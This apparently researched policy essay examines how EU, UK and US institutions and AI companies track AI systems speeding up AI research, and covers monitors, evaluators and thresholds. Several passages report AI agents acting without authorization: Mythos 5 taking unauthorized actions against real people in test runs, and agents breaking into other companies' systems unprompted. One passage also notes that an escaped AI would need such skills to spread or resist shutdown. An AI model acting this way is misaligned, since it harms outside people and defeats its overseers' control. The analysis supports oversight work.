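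There are two large gaps. First, companies define their own tiers, so a company could set the worrying level well above anything it expects to build soon. Second, the full report is due only when a company places a model on the European market. If a company kept its best research agent to itself, the AI Office would learn about the agent mainly from what the company disclosed about its plans for other models.

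### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

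The Commission can therefore ask a company for its AI R&D results and, if the answers are unsatisfactory, for access to the model, without first suspecting a malicious user. Signatories must also use qualified independent testers, unless a comparable model has already proved safe or they cannot find one after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recommends that testers' access include the model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

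The Commission needs people who can run the tests to make full use of its legal power. When the Code appeared, its chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They cited UK AISI as the model to follow, because it had recruited leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it had no regulation to enforce.

### Why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1

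Britain's experience in September 2026 showed the weakness of expertise without legal power. On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted cybersecurity and biology specialists, without first letting UK AISI test it. Jones (2026) says in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

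The two had worked together closely. A year earlier, Ticong recounts, Anthropic had said that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, along with versions it did not release and internal security information.

Anthropic has not fully explained the decision. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The government had already intervened in June, when it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). According to Jones, the Commerce Department was worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White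 House is now deciding who gets access*).

Later in September, news reports gave a more specific explanation, although for other models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House made the request because it wanted to protect American systems before sharing the models with partners.

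The same policy may have kept Mythos 5.1 from the British, but the evidence is mixed. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model around the week Mythos 5.1 came out. It had also tested Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organizations. American testers may have finished with those models in time, or officials may have enforced the policy unevenly.

An earlier incident may also have motivated the decision on Mythos 5.1. On August 4, four weeks before the launch, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during tests in which the institute had left internet access on. This happened in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards, but none of these reports links the incident to the decision.

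The White House then changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the administration. Britain lost and regained its access within weeks because of decisions in Washington, with no change in British law or the institute's mandate.

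For AI R&D testing, the loss was probably smaller than it looked. Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Fable 5.1 share the same underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so UK AISI could presumably have run its programming and research tasks on Fable 5.1 after release. But testing then would have been too late to influence the safeguards at launch, and Anthropic's own researchers may already have been using the model for months.

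### Voluntary access and legal power

Britain has named loss of control as a reason for testing since 2023, but it has no legal power to make companies cooperate. The UK government writes in a factsheet on the Trends Report that the institute's findings help companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions", but a company can ignore the findings or withhold its model. But companies may share more with a trusted partner than with a regulator that can fine them, and the institute's early access to Anthropic's unreleased models went well beyond what a formal information request would probably have produced.

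The Commission can insist, but only if the model has been placed on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, so it could argue that it had never placed the model on that market. The Commission would have a good reply if Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1, the more restricted version, in Europe. The Code generally treats different versions of a model as one model when assessing risk, including versions with few or no safeguards, so a company could not easily shield the less restricted version by renaming it.

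American policy could still limit what the AI Office sees. Signatories must give the office their reports without redactions, "unless they are required by national security laws" that bind the signatory. An informal request from the White House, like the one in September, would not meet that condition, but a formal American secrecy order might. Such an order could force a company to redact the details of a model's abilities that the Commission most needed to see.

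## 2025 and 2026: what company evidence shows that outside tests miss

A pre-release test measures what a model can do on tasks set by outside testers. A government cannot learn from such a test how much of a company's research the model already does, or whether the next model will arrive sooner as a result. Only the companies have that evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of it in 2026.

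### Code as a measure of research

Anthropic's simplest figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. The company put it at 80% in June 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September it was over 90%, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's October securities filing.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, argued in 2025 that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code.

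The volume of code is also a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code as before in the second quarter of 2026, and over 45 times the 2024 level in the third. If both figures use the same baseline, the amount of code per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months. Estimates of the company's research progress show no comparable increase.

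Thomas Kwa of METR has explained why writing eight times as much code need not make research eight times as fast. A reader of Kwa's essay added an example. If coding used to take half of a project's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, making coding instant would at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that people now write far more code for each result, presumably because they try ideas that were not worth the effort before.

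### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, uses a more ambitious measure, based on a scale from Epoch AI that grades how large a part AI plays in research. At one stage AI collaborates with people, and at a higher stage it leads. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading as making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. People still supervise work that Claude leads.

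According to ratings by Anthropic's own models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. The Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) dates the 1% starting point to March. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. Since 26% and 90% add up to more than 100%, some of the work Claude led must also count as collaboration.

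The rating has weaknesses. A Claude model may overrate another Claude model's contribution, and leading is hard to distinguish from collaborating when a person approves each step of an agent's plan. But a rise from 1% to 26% in about half a year is too large to dismiss as noise, unless the rating method changed.

The figure still does not measure speed. A team might run the same ten experiments a week as before, at the same pace, while Claude leads four more that nobody would previously have thought worth running. Claude would then lead 4 of 14 experiments, or 29%, although the team's original research would be no faster. If Claude had instead taken over 26% of the original work and done it instantly, the formula for partial automation would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

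Anthropic published two other measures with this one. The first covered AI agents, about 30,000 of which were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic check screened each action first and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked at least 21,000 actions. This count doesn't show how many harmful actions got through, which would matter more for loss of control. The second measure covered computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out.

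OpenAI instead measures the effort agents put in. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, whereas in June agents had put in less effort than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was spending over $600 a day on them at public prices. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, so agents do not account for the whole increase.

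OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its usage figures. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to scale up.

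### From faster staff to faster progress

Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI is an unreliable way to fill this gap. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

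The trial used models from early 2025, so its results are out of date. METR published newer results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) and a related article. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Many programmers had withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, so the experiment left out the tasks on which AI helped most.

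By October 2026, Anthropic's staff said in emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even an accurate measure of how much faster staff work would not show how much faster the company's research progresses. Anthropic observed a productivity gain of about fourfold, and had earlier estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post, disputes this and offers a guess that speeding up each worker about fivefold would be enough. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight. No test of a model can settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how long researchers wait for chips, reviews and training runs.

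METR tried to measure progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

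The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look steeper.

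METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. These judgments address the question governments care about much more directly than a coding test score does, but they come from a small team and cover only one company.

### The companies' own thresholds

Each of the three leading American developers has set a threshold for AI R&D capability in its safety framework. The table uses Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten in February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

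| Threshold | Trigger | Main evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early warning | AI makes research about twice as fast as it would be without AI | Capability trends, internal research tests, staff surveys | A published Risk Report that argues whether the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher has, in effect, a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Coding, machine learning and paper-replication tests | Stronger security against theft of the model |
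| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | As above, plus the actual pace of progress | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Research engineering tests such as RE-Bench | Stronger security and a safety review |
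| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | As above | Stricter security and a safety review |

None of these triggers requires a malicious user. Several also describe an effect on research, which a company can observe only after it starts using the model.

OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below its High level in August 2025. Google DeepMind found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its thresholds. OpenAI's "research intern" of September 2026 sounds much like the assistant in its High threshold, but the intern is described as doing "well-defined tasks", and one could argue that a mid-career engineer does more.

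Anthropic's judgments are the best documented because METR reviewed them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic's staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before that point.

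The August report covered stronger models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR also read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

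METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

METR's later finding that progress had doubled does not prove that Anthropic crossed the line either. METR compared the company with its own past, whereas Anthropic compares its research with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace rose to 3 instead, with the same share due to AI, AI made research about 2.1 times as fast. Both figures are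 probably somewhat low because they leave out the help that AI was already giving before October 2025.

It is also unclear how much crossing the threshold would have changed. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, and critics attacked the decision in a public statement that November. Crossing the threshold now mainly obliges the company to explain itself, and outsiders can rely on that explanation only as far as they can check the evidence for it.

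### Worn-out tests

The standard coding test has lost much of its value. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair problems that CAISI used to compare American and Chinese models. OpenAI had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

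That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers might score at most around 84%. GPT-5.5 scored 81% in CAISI's May 2026 comparison, close to that ceiling. PortBench, CAISI's private test, was therefore probably the better measure of GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4.

The bigger problem for a safety threshold is that once models score near the maximum on a test, a company can no longer use it to rule anything out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 5% on machine learning tasks in the British tests of 2024 was decent evidence that it could not automate research. A score near the maximum could come from a useful assistant or from a system that could run a laboratory. Companies then turn to surveys and internal data, which outsiders cannot replicate. METR noted in November that models were also nearing the maximum score on Anthropic's own benchmarks.

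OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which involves no test questions that could leak. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One difficulty is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make its research agents much better without changing the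 loss.

### Choosing what to try

The usual tests also provide little evidence about research judgment, the skill of knowing which ideas are worth testing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models, scored below it.

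With 92 pairs, someone who guessed every answer would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result in August was barely distinguishable from guessing. The newer models may be no worse than the older ones. But the results show no improvement in judgment over a period when coding and mathematics improved.

Experts' labels are opinions, and experts disagree about research. A model could in principle lose points because it has better taste than the people who wrote the labels. Checking this would mean carrying out the proposals, which would be slow and expensive.

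Anthropic has found more progress on smaller decisions. In an internal experiment described by The Next Web, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The two experiments' results are compatible, because choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing the project, since the goal is fixed and earlier results are available.

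Poor judgment also matters less when experiments are quick to implement. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. A company with mediocre taste and very fast agents might still find good ideas by testing many bad ones, until it runs out of chips. A low score on TASTE is therefore some reassurance that AI won't fully automate research, but much less that it won't double the pace. Consistent with this, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life".

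### The months before release

Developers use new models in their own research before releasing them, so a test just before release may come too late when the concern is AI R&D. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models and learned when each model had become available to most employees, which outsiders would miss by watching releases. A model that is never released can still help build its successor, and a government institute whose testing arrangement is based on releases might never hear of it.

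Google DeepMind's framework extends safety reviews to large internal deployments once a model reaches the framework's AI R&D thresholds. The European Code of Practice calls for signatories to describe how they use AI in their own development. But both depend on the company to describe its use accurately, which someone outside its chain of command would have to check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

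On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some details would help malicious users or competitors, so outside evaluators would see the details and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wanted evaluators who held no equity in the companies they assessed. It was also working on narrower terms with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

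In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Such evaluators could gather evidence that a pre-release test cannot provide. They could see when staff start using a new model, ask which tasks staff have handed over to it, and compare the pace of progress before and after. They could also compare the company's public statements with its private ones, as METR did with the factor of 1.97. They could do all of this even if the company is not planning a release.

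Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove information from them. In the assessment published on November 5, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. METR could say that the evidence existed and which way it had reasoned, but readers had to trust METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal.

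Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument, especially for anyone worried about a race, because a public account of how to speed up AI research might speed it up. A government institute with staff cleared to read the full version could check the work without publishing the details, but the companies' arrangements do not require them to give any institute that version.

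METR's access had other limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, so the public still depends on the company's own figure of 6%. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR assigned a colleague without that conflict to review this person's work.

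METR was at Anthropic by invitation, as Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026) notes, and it recognized that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized the redactions. Even an honest evaluator in that position can have reason to be selective about which objections it raises.

Finally, METR published its view of the July 15 models on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it would have made more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months. Permanent evaluators could report sooner if they and the company agreed on how quickly to publish.

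### The case for simple tests

Ordinary capability tests are still useful. They are inexpensive enough for an institute to run on every important model, and they don't require access to a company's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

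Outside tests also allow comparisons that company measures do not. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays measure different things, and neither company could easily calculate the other's number from published information. CAISI ran the same tests on models from several American and Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have announced no arrangement like METR's, so a test of the finished model may be the only evidence a foreign government can get.

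Tests can also give earlier warning than company evidence. A company cannot hand over research to a model that is unable to do it, so a rise in skill should appear on a good test before the company's progress speeds up. A government that waited for proof of acceleration would learn of it only after it had begun. If the developer agrees, an institute can test a model months before release, as Britain's institute has sometimes done with Anthropic's models.

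Even the inside assessments depended on such tests. METR's estimate that progress had doubled relied heavily on an index built from benchmarks. METR also found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and its own testing of Opus 4.6 was part of what persuaded it that the model was safe in this respect. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the company's report alone.

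## June to December 2026: the American threshold is written for cyber capability

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most dangerous models before release. The order measures danger only by cyber capability. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) says the order came after reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing.

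Three days after signing the order, the president rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum, which had at least called for tests of whether a model could build other dangerous models.

### Section 3, step by step

The testing provisions are in section 3 of the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Trump gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to carry them out.

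Section 3(a) required the departments to develop a classified process for assessing "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing center CAISI, has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

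Section 3(b) required the departments to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government gets access for at most 30 days before the planned release to those partners, so a developer could offer just five.

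This timing suits cyber risks better than risks from AI R&D. Suppose a company lets its own researchers use a new model from February and gives it to trusted partners in June. The government would get access in May at the earliest. That may leave enough time to prepare for outside attackers, who cannot use the model before its release, but the company would already have been using the model for three months to help build its successor. If the company never released the model, the access period would never begin.

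Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those powers ten days later. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), his June 12 letter ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both models.

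### A research model below the threshold

Section 3 has a threshold only for cyber capability and no catch-all for other risks. A model that fell below that threshold would not be a covered frontier model, and the 30-day access period would not apply to it, even if it designed good experiments, trained better models than its developer's staff could, and had doubled the pace of its developer's research.

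Such a model may be unusual, because programming skill helps with both research and hacking. But models with similar programming skill can differ widely in cyber skill, as CAISI found in its July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap well within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

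A threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would have covered Mythos Preview and missed GPT-5.5. A threshold based on CAISI's other cyber test, a set of 285 hacking challenges, might have done the opposite, since GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher on it. The choice of benchmark can therefore determine which models are covered, and the government's choice is classified. Research skill could differ from cyber skill even more than programming skill does, but CAISI did not measure research skill.

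The NSA could bring some AI R&D under the order by interpreting "advanced cyber capabilities" broadly. It could reasonably include the ability to build a specialized hacking model, which was the misuse example in the 2024 joint reports. The benchmark could then have agents train such a model. However, this would only test research aimed at hacking, and outsiders would not know that the NSA was doing it.

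### Other routes to the same model

CAISI's agreements with developers are the most likely way for the government to test a model that is strong at AI research but scores low on cyber capability. The order does not cancel them, and their scope, "national security-related capabilities and risks", does not depend on any threshold. But they are also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

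Export controls do not depend on the threshold either, since Lutnick wrote to Anthropic before the deadline for setting one. They could keep a powerful research model out of foreign hands, but they are poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because a company's American staff could presumably still use the model to build the next one.

### The case for starting with cyber

Cyber risk has the best evidence behind it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Mythos 5's ability to find security flaws can help hospitals, banks and utilities repair their systems, but could also help attackers shut them down. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. No incident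 has shown harm from AI R&D skill as clearly.

The July incidents, in which agents broke into other companies' systems without being asked, also make cyber tests more relevant to loss of control than the order's wording suggests. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would probably need the same skills to spread or to resist being shut down, so a low cyber score is some reassurance about loss of control as well as cyberattacks. But tests of offensive capability measure what a model can do when told to attack. They don't measure whether it would attack without being told to, which is what made the July incidents alarming.

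Cyber thresholds are also easier to measure. ExploitBench gives credit for up to 16 specific achievements, from crashing the target program to running the attacker's code, and a computer can check each one. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI R&D is much harder to check, because it depends on how fast the company's research would go without AI, which nobody can observe.

The government can also act on a cyber finding. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and trusted partners can use early access to a model to repair their own systems. There is no patch for a model that speeds up AI research, and the available responses, such as closer supervision or a pause, burden the developer far more.

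There was also some agreement across parties. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House shortly before an August meeting with AI companies, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. They asked for the criteria behind the government's evaluations and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. They complained that the rules were unclear and kept changing, but did not dispute that the government should evaluate models.

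These are good reasons to test cyber capability first, but weaker reasons to test only that. If a government waits for AI R&D to cause demonstrable harm before testing for it, people may already have lost control of a system by the time the harm appears.

### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The federation argues that without an outside check, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes.

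The order is slightly less explicit than this. Section 3(a) lets the director choose the threshold, while section 3(b) leaves the decision about a particular model to "the Federal Government". The director will probably make both decisions. If the NSA set the threshold too high, dangerous models would not be covered, and the public record would look the same as if there were no dangerous models.

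The federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

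Both changes would make the cyber process more reliable without extending it to other capabilities. The federation wants to preserve the order's original goals, so its assessors would check whether the government had measured cyber capability properly. They would have no particular reason to ask about AI R&D.

The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the review is too short, or officials draw the criteria for covered models narrowly. A criterion based only on cyber capability is deliberately narrow in this way.

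### The framework nobody outside can read

The 60 days ended on August 1. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that two days later, a White House official said the framework was complete but did not describe its contents. On August 4, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

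*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments meant to measure models' offensive capabilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House also planned to exempt open models, which anyone can download. None of these accounts mentions AI R&D. The full framework could include it, but the order did not instruct the framework's drafters to do so.

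There is good reason to keep cyber tests secret, since a published benchmark could show attackers which techniques the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models on it. Keeping the list of tested capabilities secret is harder to justify, because publishing the words "cyber" and "AI R&D" would reveal little. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the whole arrangement, writing in a post on X quoted by Forlini that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that the framework, as far as leaks show, does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

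Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, doubts that participation is voluntary. She told Yicai that the framework is a system of soft compliance, because a company has no room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. In June, the government had pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, with officials approving access case by case. If Ji is right, the White House could probably get a company to submit a research model for testing despite section 3(c), but it would first have to regard AI R&D as a security risk.

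### CAISI goes quiet

While the NSA and the White House took charge of cyber testing, CAISI lost some of its public role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order.

On June 30, Budd asked the White House to let the center publish again where possible. He valued its comparisons of Chinese and American models and its warnings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests.

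The halt was incomplete. On July 17, NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and CAISI's later joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with Britain also became public. Both models are Chinese. The order to stop changed less for American models than it seems, because CAISI had published no pre-release test of one since December 2024. But the order made the public less likely to learn of any AI R&D results CAISI obtained from unreleased American models.

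The center hired a director in April and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. NIST's head then took over as acting director. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

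### A new name and a line to the White House

On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", wherever the law allowed. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order applied the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The term therefore covered the same systems as before, not just those that outgrow human control, and the center gained no authority to test anything new.

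The President's science adviser had 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, published by a Washington think tank in November, defines super intelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways. He considers it an urgent question of national readiness, partly because such systems may automate their own research. A similar legal definition would make it much harder for a testing center to ignore AI R&D.

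On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

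Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the AI industry. Supporters expect the change to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both outcomes are possible for AI R&D. Evidence that an American model was speeding up its own development would more quickly reach people who could act on it, and Cairncross already advises the NSA's director on the threshold. But the White House is also committed to keeping America's lead, so its officials might see that evidence mainly as good news. Regular publication would let outsiders see how officials had interpreted it.

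### The September pact

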